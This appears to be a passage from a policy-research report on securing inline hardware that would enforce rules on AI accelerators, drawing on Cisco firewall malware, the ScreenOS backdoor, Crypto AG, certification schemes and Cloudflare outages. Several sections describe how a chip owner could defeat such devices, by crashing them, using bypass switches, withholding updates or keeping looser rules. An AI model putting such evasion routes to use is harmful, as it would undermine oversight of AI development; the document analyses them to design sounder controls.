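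CISA found FIRESTARTER on a US civilian agency's firewall after noticing suspicious connections on the network. The attackers had used it to get back in as recently as March 2026, according to The Record.

Cisco recommends wiping the device, reinstalling the software, and replacing every password, certificate and key. An ordinary reboot leaves the malware running. Unplugging the power removes it, but Cisco discourages this because it can corrupt the device's storage. CISA told agencies not to unplug a device without instructions, probably because losing power destroys the evidence in memory.

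### CISA's orders to federal agencies

CISA can order civilian agencies to act on a security threat, and since September 2025 it has done so repeatedly for edge devices. (It had also issued an order about Ivanti's VPN gateways in 2024.)

| Date | Devices | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September 2025 | Cisco ASA and Firepower | Send CISA a copy of the memory of internet-facing ASA hardware by the next day; disconnect compromised units; retire unsupported ones by 30 September |
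| October 2025 | F5 equipment that directs and filters traffic | Take immediate emergency action |
| February 2026 | All edge devices whose makers have stopped supporting them | List them within three months; remove those already unsupported within a year; meet further deadlines over 24 months |
| 11 March 2026 (update) | Cisco equipment that connects an organisation's sites | Take new actions and submit an additional report |
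| 23 April 2026 (update) | Cisco Firepower and Secure Firewall | Check for FIRESTARTER and update by 24 April; hard-reset by 30 April |

CISA's *ED 25-03* sets the September deadlines and exempts military, intelligence and other national security systems. SecurityWeek (2026) gives the April deadlines. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, passed the October order on to cloud companies in *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025). Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* lists the first deadlines of the February order, and GovCIO Media's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* gives the 24-month span.

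The February order addresses unsupported devices, which no longer receive patches. The FBI and NCSC warned in a fact sheet that state-backed attackers use such devices to enter networks and stay there.

### Crypto AG

In ordering upgrades, CISA assumes that the maker's software can be trusted. That trust was misplaced for customers of Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that sold encryption machines to about 120 countries, including Iran, India and Pakistan. The CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought the firm in 1970. According to TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* (2020), they rigged its machines so that they could easily break the codes and read customers' messages.

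The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF exposed the operation in February 2020, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. They learned of it from a leaked classified CIA history, not from examining a machine. A Swiss parliamentary committee then investigated for nine months. It found that the Swiss intelligence service had known of the CIA's role since 1993 and later worked with the Americans to collect foreign intelligence, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*. In its report, GPDel (2021), the committee criticised the service for playing down the affair even after a 2019 internal review.

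There was no repair. Crypto AG went into liquidation in 2018, two years before the public learned who had owned it.

### Causes and remedies

The Cisco campaigns began by exploiting code that parses complex input from untrusted sources. The NCSC notes that the firewall's main program contains a large amount of code for handling VPN web traffic. The usual remedy is a small code base, and the Cisco case is fairly direct evidence for it, because firewalls running the same software were not vulnerable if their VPN web services were turned off. Owners could turn these services off and keep their IPsec tunnels, which expose much less code to untrusted input.

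But small code is not always easy to check. The ScreenOS routines that disabled the second generator are only 27 lines long in Checkoway and colleagues' reconstruction. Several experienced researchers who already suspected an error there missed it, because one routine changed a counter that the other relied on. Checkoway and colleagues recommend writing security code so that a reader can understand each piece without reading the rest.

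Remote management adds a second way in. The fixed ScreenOS password worked over two common remote login methods, so anyone who knew it and could reach the login service could become an administrator. Accepting logins only from a separate internal port would have kept most outsiders from using the password, though this is inferred from how the password worked and no one has measured the benefit. That restriction would not have kept out the Cisco attackers, who came in through a service meant for outside users. Once inside, they created their own management channel, and LINE VIPER could receive commands through the short test messages that engineers use to check whether a machine is reachable.

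Designers use digital signatures to protect update channels, but the evidence that signatures work is mixed. In 2025 Cisco found altered start-up software only on models without Secure Boot, and CISA judged that Secure Boot on newer models would have detected the change. This is good evidence that signature checks stopped that technique. But FIRESTARTER hid in a different layer and survived upgrades on devices with Secure Boot. The ScreenOS intruder changed the source code before Juniper released it, so a signature would only have confirmed that the altered software came from Juniper.

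The gateway that Checkoway and colleagues bought accepted their modified software without a valid signature, because nobody had installed the certificate needed to check signatures. A company protecting itself can install the certificate, but the checks have to be compulsory on a device meant to constrain its owner.

The main remedy for a subverted supplier is an open design that customers can examine. Outsiders explained the ScreenOS flaw within days of Juniper's announcement, working from the published software without the source code. They could have done so at any time in the previous seven years, but nobody found the flaw until Juniper said that something was wrong. An open design therefore helps only if someone competent examines it. It also has to include the reasons for every constant, since a reader can check each line of a program and still not know whether someone holds the master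 key to its constant Q. Crypto AG's customers would have learned nothing about the weakness of their ciphers by testing whether messages encrypted and decrypted correctly, because a weak cipher passes that test too.

### What an updatable rule engine would inherit

The guarantee processor in the flexHEG proposal would need an update path, because its software will probably contain flaws and nobody can write the rules of a future agreement in advance. Anyone who took over that path could weaken the rules or halt accelerators in many data centres at once. If the processor also handles unencrypted traffic, they might be able to read it too. So even AI companies that accept the rules have reason to worry about the update path.

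The obvious design stores a public key in each processor and accepts only updates with a matching signature. That key would have much the same role as Q in ScreenOS, and an intruder who replaced it would gain the authority meant for the regulator. Checkoway and colleagues point out that adding secret access to a program without such a feature requires much larger changes, which are easier to notice. A device with fixed rules would be harder to subvert quietly for the same reason, but nobody could repair it or adapt it to a new agreement.

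Requiring signatures from several rival states would stop an intruder who had broken into only one state's systems. An intruder who altered the code before the states signed it would still succeed unless each state examined the code and built the finished software itself.

Designers could also limit what an update can change. If updates can only alter values in a table, such as the maximum bytes per day or the list of chips allowed to connect, an attacker who sends a false update can set a bad limit but would find it much harder to install hidden software. However, a rule that recognises forbidden training runs would have to be written as software, and regulators would probably want to revise that kind of rule most often.

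Repairs could also be slower than with firewalls, because the owner of a constrained chip might refuse an update to keep a flaw it can exploit. Cisco's customers had every reason to install the fixes, yet tens of thousands of devices still lacked them four days later. A regulator could make the processor block the accelerator until the latest version is installed, but then whoever issues the updates could shut down the accelerators by withholding one. An owner in another country would reasonably fear that during a dispute between governments.

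CISA detected FIRESTARTER by monitoring the network around the firewall. A passive tap on the guarantee processor's outgoing link could similarly give the owner and an inspector a record that the processor's software can't alter. But if the processor encrypted its messages, the tap would reveal only the traffic pattern.

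## What does certification show about an inline device?

Few organisations that bought Juniper's or Cisco's firewalls could examine the software inside them. Most buyers of security equipment rely on certification, in which someone other than the maker tests the product and publishes the result. The result covers specific claims about one version of the product, so its value depends on who did the testing, which requirements they used, and what has changed since.

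### Four schemes

The NSA certifies encryptors for classified information, such as the TACLANE, as Type 1 products. The agency writes the requirements, follows the design as the maker develops it, and tests the result. The requirements and test reports are mostly secret, so an outsider learns little beyond the highest classification the device may protect. Defense One reports that an encryptor for internet packets must also pass interoperability tests to carry the HAIPE label.

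FIPS 140-3 is an American and Canadian government standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that holds keys and runs ciphers. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016), independent accredited laboratories test each module, and a joint programme of the two governments reviews their reports. The maker chooses the laboratory and pays it. Lawlor (2025), in a talk on behalf of a testing laboratory, counted 23 such laboratories worldwide. The standard has four levels:

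| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Approved algorithms, correctly implemented, with self-tests |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks |
| 3 | A module that erases its keys when someone opens the cover |
| 4 | A casing that detects penetration from any direction, and protection against abnormal voltage and temperature |

SafeLogic, a company that sells validated modules, points out that the cryptography is equally strong at every level. The higher levels mainly protect the keys from someone with physical access to the device.

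Common Criteria, the international scheme used to evaluate the diodes described earlier, covers almost any security product. A commercial laboratory tests the product against its security target, and a national agency certifies the result. The seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, describe how thoroughly the product was evaluated, from basic testing up to mathematical proof, not how much it does. A diode with one simple rule can therefore reach EAL7, while a firewall with thousands of functions can't realistically get near it. Governments and companies also write protection profiles, shared lists of requirements for one type of product, to make products comparable.

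The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme (CSfC) lets an agency protect classified data without a Type 1 device. The agency picks two commercial encryption products from an NSA list and runs one encrypted tunnel inside the other, following a published NSA design. To get on the list, a product generally needs a Common Criteria evaluation and FIPS-validated cryptography, so CSfC inherits the strengths and weaknesses of both schemes.

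| Scheme | Who tests | Against what | What stays secret | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | The NSA | Its own requirements | Most requirements, the design and the results | Years, often with delays |
| CSfC | Laboratories test the products; the NSA approves the design | Protection profiles and a published design | Test details and source code | Depends on both products |
| FIPS 140-3 | A private laboratory, then government reviewers | A public standard | The detailed test report and usually the source code | About a year at level 1 |
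| Common Criteria | A private laboratory, then a national agency | A security target, often based on a protection profile | Source code and most test details | Roughly six months with a profile; often one to two years at higher levels |

A FIPS laboratory publishes a security policy for each module, leaving out the proprietary details. NIST's *Modules In Process* lists this policy and the detailed test report among the documents the laboratory submits. A buyer can therefore read the claims made for the module, but has to trust the laboratory and the reviewers that those claims are true.

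### When two layers count as one

CSfC relies on two products having independent flaws. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance, in a given year, of knowing an unrepaired flaw in any one product. If the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both products is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. Adding a second ordinary product then helps as much as making the first one ten times safer, and costs much less.

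The calculation changes if both products contain the same component. Let c be the chance that the attacker knows a flaw in the shared component, and q the chance of knowing one in the rest of a given product. The attacker can defeat both with probability

c + (1 − c)q²

The table keeps each product's total risk at 10 percent and changes only how much of it comes from the shared component. The percentages are invented, since nobody knows the real ones.

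| Risk from the shared component | One product | Two products | Three products |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 2% | 10% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Even a small overlap in risk between layers removes most of the benefit of combining them. With 2 percent shared risk, two layers are nearly three times as easy to defeat as two independent layers, and a third barely helps.

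OpenSSL, a free cryptographic library that many companies build into their products, has caused a shared failure of this kind. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, an OpenSSL flaw that let outsiders read parts of a machine's memory, sometimes including its secret keys. Two competitors, Juniper and Fortinet, both had to repair VPN products. An organisation that had put one company's TLS tunnel inside the other's could have had the same flaw in both layers.

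CSfC's rules are meant to prevent this. The two products normally have to come from different makers, or from one maker that can show the NSA that its products are sufficiently independent, and each layer has its own certificate authority. However, certificates held by different companies can cover identical code. In late November 2026, Canonical, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Oracle, SAP and Wind River all had modules with OpenSSL in their names under review, according to NIST's *Modules In Process List*. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, reports that OpenSSL now offers to "rebrand" its FIPS certificate, so a company can hold one in its own name for the unchanged module.

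Rival states could use the same reasoning on accelerator links, with each state supplying one of two devices in series. A forbidden workload would have to get past both. But the chip's owner would have physical possession of both devices, a shared weakness that CSfC doesn't have to consider. A laboratory that learned to open one enclosure without triggering its alarm would have a head start on opening the other.

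### Waiting for the certificate

The NSA certified a 100 Mb/s HAIPE in February 2004, five months later than planned, and a 10 Gb/s model in June 2007, 19 months later than planned. Defense One reports that the 10 Gb/s model followed a May 2004 version of the HAIPE specification, which didn't support routing protocols, so operators had to program fixed routes by hand. Version 3 was already out by the time the model was certified, and a February 2007 policy required that version in devices that agencies bought from fiscal 2009 onwards.

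FIPS 140-3 has had worse delays. The programme began accepting modules for review in 2022 and had finished only 19 by February 2024, according to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP’s FIPS 140 Queue*. To shorten the queue, it issued interim certificates, which lasted two years instead of five. According to atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024), these involved a less rigorous review and therefore gave less assurance.

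Lawlor estimated in October 2025 that a level 1 validation takes about a year, of which only two to four months is testing. Dated histories on sec-certs, a site that tracks public certification records, are consistent with this. The table draws on the site's *AWS Nitro Card Security Engine SSMAE*, *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* and *Amazon Linux 2023 GnuTLS Cryptographic Module*. All the times in the table start after the laboratory has submitted its report.

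| Module | Waiting for a reviewer | Under review | Resolving comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Nitro security engine | 329 days | 25 days | 23 days | 377 days |
| Intel network controller | 250 days | 50 days | 41 days | 341 days |
| Amazon Linux GnuTLS | 464 days | 43 days | 319 days | 826 days, unfinished in May 2026 |

In the two finished cases, reviewers spent between 25 and 50 days on modules that had waited most of a year. These delays reflect a shortage of reviewers more than careful scrutiny. They are not a random sample, so a typical wait could be shorter or longer.

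The review queue has shrunk recently. FedRAMP (2026) counted 285 modules in review in July 2026, and NIST's list had 181 on 30 November, including current firewall software from Fortinet, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks. Another 226 modules were in laboratories at that point, according to NIST's *IUT List*. One entry was the CN Series, a family of inline encryptors from the Australian company Senetas, which had been on that list since September 2025.

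A device for accelerator links can tolerate less delay than an office firewall. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that a generation of accelerators stays useful for frontier AI development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor's launch. If a device worked with only one generation, a delay like that of the 10 Gb/s HAIPE would take up about half of that period.

### What happened in September 2026

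Under the schedule in NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the programme stopped accepting new modules under the previous version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, in April 2022 and moved all remaining certificates to a "historical" list on 22 September 2026. Agencies may keep using these modules in existing systems, but 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) notes that they should no longer choose them for new purchases.

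If the replacement for their module was still in the certification queue, cloud companies that serve the government could switch to a different module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate. Otherwise, FedRAMP told them to record an open vulnerability, whether they stayed on the old module or moved early to the uncertified replacement. FedRAMP acknowledged the backlog but declined to help them choose.

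One of the expired certificates was for the IBM 4769, a tamper-responding card that handles cryptographic keys for servers. NIST's *Certificate #4079* (2021) now lists the card's status as "Historical", and the only reason given is the end of FIPS 140-2. That change did not make the card any easier to break into. A certificate can be missing because the device failed, because nobody tested it, or because a date passed, and a treaty that relied on certificates would have to distinguish these cases.

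### Certified or patched

A FIPS validation applies to one exact version of a module and, for software, to the operating environments in which the laboratory tested it. A patch creates a different version, so an operator who learns of a serious flaw may have to choose between keeping the certified version, which attackers can break into, and installing a patch that has not been certified.

Certification can take much longer than the time allowed for an urgent security update. In April 2026, CISA gave agencies about a day to update their Cisco firewalls against FIRESTARTER. Hurst found that 19 months passed between OpenSSL's release of new algorithms designed to resist quantum computers, in April 2025, and the certificate that covers them. Companies that build OpenSSL into their products then still had to package and test the certified version. A customer whose supplier had built the library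 into a larger program couldn't replace it alone.

Each scheme deals with the conflict differently:

- **FIPS 140-3:** A maker can submit a repair for a publicly reported flaw through a shorter process than a full validation. The repaired version still has no certificate until the programme accepts it.
- **Common Criteria:** The national agency can extend a certificate to a new version if the changes are minor. Major changes need a new evaluation.
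- **Type 1:** The NSA controls both the certificate and the approval of updates, and its customers are mostly in one government that can order them to install a repair. Little about the process is public.
- **CSfC:** An agency can patch one layer while the other keeps protecting the data. This works unless the flaw is in both.

CSfC's approach is the most useful of the four for an urgent repair because nobody has to certify the patch before the danger has passed. Two devices in series on an accelerator link could provide the same extra time for a repair. But where the device constrains its owner, the owner could exploit the period in which only one layer works, and might prolong it by reporting problems with the patch.

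### Certified devices that were later broken

The IBM 4758, a predecessor of the 4769, was the first device to reach level 4 under the original version of the FIPS standard. Banks used it to guard the keys that protect cash-machine PINs. In 2001 Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, of Cambridge University, extracted keys from one without touching its casing. They gave its key-management software a series of legitimate commands that its designers hadn't expected anyone to combine, then used an inexpensive programmable chip to complete the attack. The attack needed an insider's permissions.

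The level 4 validation covered the casing and the basic firmware but not the key-management software running on top, so the evaluators had not made a mistake about the parts they tested. IBM changed the software in response. A guarantee processor whose rule-checking software had not been evaluated would have the same gap, and its owner, like Bond and Clayton's insider, would be allowed to send it commands all day.

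The Infineon case is harder to excuse, because the flaw was in the cryptography itself. Infineon, a German chip maker, supplied security chips for identity cards, laptops and login tokens. Its code for generating RSA keys took a shortcut that left a pattern in them. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that anyone could recognise the pattern from the public half of a key and, for some common key sizes, calculate the secret half at an affordable cost. Estonia had to suspend the digital certificates on roughly 750,000 identity cards. The chips had been certified under Common Criteria, and 808bits lists the flaw, known as ROCA, among several found in FIPS-validated modules.

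As with Crypto AG's ciphers, an ordinary functional test could not expose the problem. An evaluator would have had to ask how the code chose its prime numbers and whether that method left too few possible primes. The Masaryk researchers noticed the pattern by analysing large numbers of keys, which any laboratory could have done.

Another Infineon flaw lasted longer. In 2024 the French security company NinjaLab recovered secret signing keys from Infineon chips by measuring their electromagnetic emissions, the same kind of leak that Bell's engineers had found during the Second World War. NinjaLab reported that the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations. An attacker needs the device in hand and expensive equipment, which protects most owners of a login token, but the owner of an AI chip would have both.

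Certification can introduce a flaw. FIPS requires a module to test itself when it starts up, and in one model of YubiKey, a login token, data left over from those tests made some of the first random numbers partly predictable. 808bits observes that this certified model was weaker than the consumer model sold alongside it. It also quotes an unnamed sales engineer as saying that over 90 percent of customers who buy FIPS-enabled key-storage devices switch FIPS mode off. That figure is one person's estimate, but many products do let customers switch the mode off, and a device meant to constrain its owner could not.

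These cases show where to look for gaps in certification: in software outside the tested boundary, in design choices that ordinary tests can't reveal, and in differences between the tested code and the code customers receive. On the last, Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* argues that public records reveal "almost nothing" about whether the shipped code behaves as the evaluators assumed. The cases don't show that certification is worthless. Nobody has a good comparison of how often certified and uncertified devices fail, and researchers tend to attack famous certified ones. Even 808bits, a sharp critic, credits the FIPS programme with driving many bad cryptographic products off the market.

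Few products have reached FIPS level 4. IBM's coprocessors are the best-known family, and atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates* lists the newer 4770, certified at that level in 2023. FIPS 140-3 certificates for two versions of the 4770 were still pending in late November 2026. These cards are the closest certified precedent for flexHEG's secure enclosure, since each has a working processor inside a casing that responds to intrusion. But they use a small fraction of an accelerator's power, so they provide little evidence about whether the same protection could surround a chip that needs liquid cooling.

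### Parties who share no certifier

All four schemes assume that the buyer trusts the certifier. A rival government has good reason not to trust the NSA, which certifies encryptors but also designed Dual EC and breaks foreign codes. Common Criteria certificates are accepted more widely, because about 30 countries recognise one another's. But China and Russia are not among them, and automatic recognition covers only basic assurance levels and certain shared profiles.

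Chinese companies use the North American scheme. Alibaba Cloud and the camera maker Hikvision both had modules in NIST's review queue in November 2026, presumably because they want to sell to customers who require the certificate. The Chinese government might still not accept an American-certified device on its own AI chips. Petrie and Aarne propose flexHEG's open design for parties in this position.

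Nuclear arms control has the longest experience with this problem. An inspector watching a country dismantle a warhead wants proof that the sealed container holds one, while the host country wants to keep the warhead's design secret. Starting in the 1990s, researchers tried to satisfy both with an information barrier, a radiation detector whose computer compares the measurements with agreed thresholds and shows only a green or red light. The host has to be certain that the box leaks nothing else, and the inspector has to be certain that the green light reflects a real measurement.

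The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency built working prototypes of information barriers for warhead inspections under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. Britain and Norway later jointly designed one and rehearsed inspections with a mock weapon. Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, at Princeton, built one around the 6502, a 1970s processor with only a few thousand transistors. The chip's designers could hardly have planted a back door for warhead inspections decades later, and an inspector can examine its circuits with an ordinary microscope.

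The researchers didn't produce a way for both sides to certify the same device. Whoever last had it in private could have altered it. The parties can reduce this risk by building many copies and letting the inspector choose at random which to use and which to take home for examination. But once a device has measured a real warhead, the host usually won't let it leave, because it might contain secrets. nacicankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes three decades of such work as a failure and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". The work did fail to establish mutual trust, but the judgement is harsh on the prototypes. Politics also played a part, since the Trilateral Initiative ended without anyone putting its system into service, and no treaty has since forced governments to complete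 the work.

Modern chips make the examination harder. nacicankaya notes that researchers have shown a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits, and that even an electron microscope may barely reveal the change. Even scanning a finished chip and checking that its layout matches the published design is an open research problem, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Designers of a device for accelerator links can't avoid these difficulties by using a processor as simple as the 6502, because the device may have to handle terabits per second, whereas an information barrier can take minutes to produce one light.

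Having many identical devices would help, however. A dismantlement inspection may involve a handful of detectors, but an agreement on AI could cover many thousands of link devices. If someone had altered 1 percent of them, inspectors who took apart 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. This works only if inspectors can recognise an altered device, and it doesn't help against a flaw that the designers put in every copy.

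The ban on taking home detectors that have measured a warhead would probably have a counterpart, because a company would not want a device that had processed its model weights or held its keys to leave the building. Inspectors could examine devices freely before installation, but afterwards they would have to rely on the enclosure, or on an arrangement that lets each side watch the device's inputs and outputs instead of trusting it.

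## What happens to the traffic when the device fails?

Evaluators mostly examine working devices, but any device on a link will eventually crash, overheat or lose power. It then either fails open, passing traffic unchecked, or fails closed, blocking it. The same device can fail open after one kind of fault and closed after another.

### How a bypass switch works

An inline device can't pass traffic without power, so a designer who wants it to fail open has to add a separate bypass switch between the link and the device. The switch normally sends traffic through the device, but when the device fails, it connects the two ends of the link directly.

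The switch needs a way to detect the failure. In an older intrusion-prevention product from McAfee, the security device powers the switch through a control cable, and the switch changes over when the device fails. A device that freezes with its power still on might not trigger such a switch. Other switches therefore send small test messages, called heartbeat packets, through the device and change over if several in a row don't come out the other side. On a copper link, a relay makes the direct connection, and its spring closes the path even if the switch itself loses power. On fibre, a small moving mirror or prism redirects the light.

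A bypass switch typically needs only a few milliseconds to move, so most of the interruption comes from waiting to be sure that the device has failed. The network equipment site cloudswit.ch gives an example with a 5-second wait, during which a 400 Gb/s link can carry 250 GB. A shorter wait holds up less traffic, but the switch may then react to a brief pause and leave the link unchecked even though the device is still working.

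A heartbeat also shows only that packets can get through the device. The inspection software may have crashed while the device keeps forwarding packets. Cisco's *Snort Fail Open vs. Hardware Bypass* distinguishes Hardware Bypass, which keeps traffic flowing through a power cut, from Snort Fail Open, a setting that determines whether packets pass uninspected or get dropped when the inspection program is "busy or down".

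### Different choices for different devices

Buyers of intrusion-prevention systems often choose fail-open, which lets traffic through when the device fails. They usually have other defences behind it, so an hour without it will probably do no harm, while a stopped link disrupts the business immediately. An encryptor's plaintext bypass lets only a few header fields across, but an encryptor that failed open would send everything over the outside line unencrypted, and a leak can't be undone. The two sites would lose contact anyway, because the distant encryptor rejects unencrypted packets.

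Defaults vary by maker. The ports on McAfee's device failed closed, and a customer who wanted fail-open had to buy the bypass switch separately. A deployment guide for another McAfee model recommends installing two devices so that one can take over if the other fails. Cisco's older intrusion-prevention devices let traffic through by default when the inspection processes failed or stopped for an upgrade, according to htarra (2009), a contributor to the company's support forum.

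NIST's *Guidelines on Firewalls and Firewall Policy* (2009) recommends that firewalls block all traffic that no rule permits. This "deny by default" policy applies to a working firewall, so a company could follow it and still install a bypass switch. NIST's advice on failure is mostly about staying online, and it suggests that buyers consider whether they need a second firewall that can take over if the first one fails.

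The US Defense Department is stricter. Under a requirement reproduced in STIG Viewer's *The IDPS must fail securely in the event of an operational failure* (2017), an intrusion-prevention device that can no longer inspect traffic must stop forwarding it or keep enforcing its existing policies. Networks that need to stay online should use redundant devices instead of failing open, because an attacker may have caused the failure. A related requirement in STIG Viewer (2020) covers start-up and shutdown, when a device might forward packets before it has loaded its rules. However, the department concedes that operators usually can't test this behaviour on a live network and accepts a statement from the vendor as evidence, so a device's behaviour on failure may be among its least tested features.

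### Cloudflare's outages

The American company Cloudflare filters and delivers traffic for about 20 percent of websites. Visitors' requests pass through its servers, which run its firewall software, before reaching the site.

On 2 July 2019, a Cloudflare engineer released a firewall rule meant to detect a common attack on web pages. The rule included a search for "anything, then anything, then an equals sign" (Graham-Cumming, 2019, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*). The software tried every way of dividing the text between the two "anythings", so the work grew much faster than the text. Checking "x=x" took 23 steps, but checking "x=" followed by 20 letters took 555. The rule was in a test mode that blocked nothing, but the servers still had to run it, and it soon used almost all of their processing capacity. Weeks earlier, engineers had accidentally removed a safeguard against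 excessive processor use while trying to make the firewall more efficient.

Cloudflare's firewall failed closed by accident, and the company lost about 80 percent of its traffic in an outage that lasted 27 minutes. Engineers ended the outage by manually switching the firewall off worldwide. They were slow to do so partly because the login system for their own tools depended on the failed servers. They then ran the network without the firewall for 45 minutes while they confirmed the cause and tested a fix.

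Afterwards, Cloudflare restored the safeguard, checked all 3,868 rules and began replacing the search software with a version that has a guaranteed limit on its running time. It also decided to release non-emergency rules in stages. These changes made a similar fault less likely, but the staff on duty still had to choose between stopping traffic and letting it pass.

Cloudflare (2025) traces its outage of 18 November 2025 to a change in database permissions, which doubled the size of a file that its servers used to recognise bots. The company's newer software had room for 200 entries, so it crashed on the longer file and returned errors. The older software kept passing traffic but gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots turned real people away. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and all systems were normal after nearly six. A fail-open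 device could cause similar problems if other equipment acts on whatever value the failed part sends.

On 5 December, another fault stopped about 28 percent of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. Engineers triggered it by turning off an internal testing tool while strengthening the firewall against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) treats the incident as trading one risk for another, since the engineers were hurrying to close a security hole.

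Cloudflare then announced that its systems would fail open where they had been dropping requests. Its *Code Orange* (2026) describes a more selective policy, in place by May 2026. A server that can't read a new configuration keeps using the last good one, which the company calls "fail stale". If there is no usable old version, the service passes or stops traffic depending on which does less harm; bot detection, for example, passes it. This order suits a company that serves its customers, but on a device meant to constrain its owner, the owner could keep the old, looser rules by corrupting every update that tightened them.

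### How a fault becomes an off switch

If a device fails open, anyone who can crash or overload it can disable its protection. Cisco's fail-open setting applies even when the inspection program is only busy, so traffic designed to overload the device could let data through uninspected as well as slow the link. An overload can take little data. In the 2019 outage, ordinary web requests caused one because a search pattern was slow to run.

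The owner of an AI chip would have easier ways to make the device fail, such as cutting its power, blocking its cooling or repeating whatever input crashed it last time. A bypass switch would be especially dangerous on this link because it provides a ready-made path around the device. Designers would have to leave it out or put it inside the secure enclosure, controlled by a part that the owner can't reach.

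If the device fails closed, the owner gains nothing by crashing it, because the chip loses its connection. But a foreign government or a competitor might want to crash it for the same reason. Someone who found an input that stops the guarantee processor, and a way to deliver it, could halt a rival's data centre without touching the accelerators.

Failing closed also encourages people to find another route. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security (2025) that several high-profile websites sent visitors around Cloudflare for about eight hours during the November 2025 outage. The sites stayed up but lost Cloudflare's filtering, and attackers could see the change in public address records. These owners bypassed protection they had wanted. An AI company that lost money whenever a link device broke would push much harder for an emergency way around it, and could cite every real outage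 as a reason to allow one.

### Failures in a large cluster

In a cluster of 100,000 inline devices, each with a mean time between failures of one million hours (about 114 years), a device would fail every ten hours on average.

One million hours may be optimistic. Gasca and Lefevre (2012), in a paper on backup firewalls, cite a failure rate of 8 percent for servers, with hard disks causing 70 percent of the failures. If the 8 percent is a yearly rate, it corresponds to about 110,000 hours between failures, or 365,000 without the disk failures:

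| Mean time between failures for one device | Time between failures among 100,000 devices | Failures in a 90-day training run |
|---|---|---|
| 110,000 hours | 1.1 hours | About 2,000 |
| 365,000 hours | 3.7 hours | About 590 |
| 1 million hours | 10 hours | 216 |
| 5 million hours | 50 hours | 43 |

One stopped link can halt a whole training run. In synchronised training, each accelerator processes its share of the data, and then all of them combine their results before any can start the next step. If one accelerator can't send its results, the others wait. After a time limit, the training software normally stops the run, replaces the disconnected accelerator with a spare and restarts from the last saved copy of the model. The cluster then repeats the work done since that copy was saved.

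The time lost when devices fail closed depends mainly on how quickly the cluster recovers. If each failure stops the run for an hour, one failure every ten hours wastes about 10 percent of the run, far more than the 1 to 2 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would tolerate in ordinary circumstances. If recovery takes five minutes, the loss is under 1 percent. Large clusters need fast recovery anyway because their other parts fail often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. If interruptions increase in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have about one every half hour, and one device failure every ten hours would add only about 5 percent to that number. Failing closed therefore looks tolerable for reliable devices, provided that they fail independently.

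But a faulty update could stop all 100,000 link devices at once. In 2019, one bad rule took down Cloudflare's whole network because its distribution system delivered changes to nearly all its machines within about 2.3 seconds. An operator could update the devices in stages, as Cloudflare now does, but an urgent repair would then take longer to reach the last ones.

When a device fails on a link to chips that answer customers' questions, the company loses sales. nacicankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* considers an active tap on the only link between a 256-GPU unit and the outside world. If the unit sells 50 billion output tokens a day at $2 per million, a failed tap stops $100,000 of revenue a day, or about $4,200 an hour. The same article's traffic calculation assumes 385,000 tokens a second, or about 33 billion a day, which would lower the loss to about $67,000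 a day. The loss would be smaller still if the company could send its customers to another unit. A single device at the edge of a 200,000-GPU data centre would carry the traffic of nearly 800 such units, so its failure would stop about $78 million of sales a day at $100,000 per unit.

### Middle courses

If two devices share each link and either can carry the traffic, the link stops only when both are broken. If devices fail independently, average one million hours between failures and take a day to replace, 100,000 redundant pairs would lose a link about once in 24 years. But the second device doubles the hardware on links where even one is expensive, and identical software can crash both at once. NIST warns that administrators may lose track of which firewall in a pair is sending its policy changes to the other. On an AI chip, the inspector would have to check both devices, since the owner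 needs only one faulty device to get data through.

The device could allow a grace period, letting the accelerator keep working for a day after a fault so that a technician can replace the device. A day on one chip is harmless, but if the owner could trigger the fault on 100,000 chips at once, that day would provide as much computation as 1,000 chips running for 100 days. The number of devices in a grace period therefore has to be limited across the whole site. If one device at the site failed every ten hours and each repair took a day, about 2.4 devices would be out of service at a time, and independent faults would put ten or more out only about 0.02 percent of the time. A regulator could allow a few devices to fail open and require the rest to fail closed. But a real defect in a batch of devices would use up the allowance and stop an honest owner's chips.

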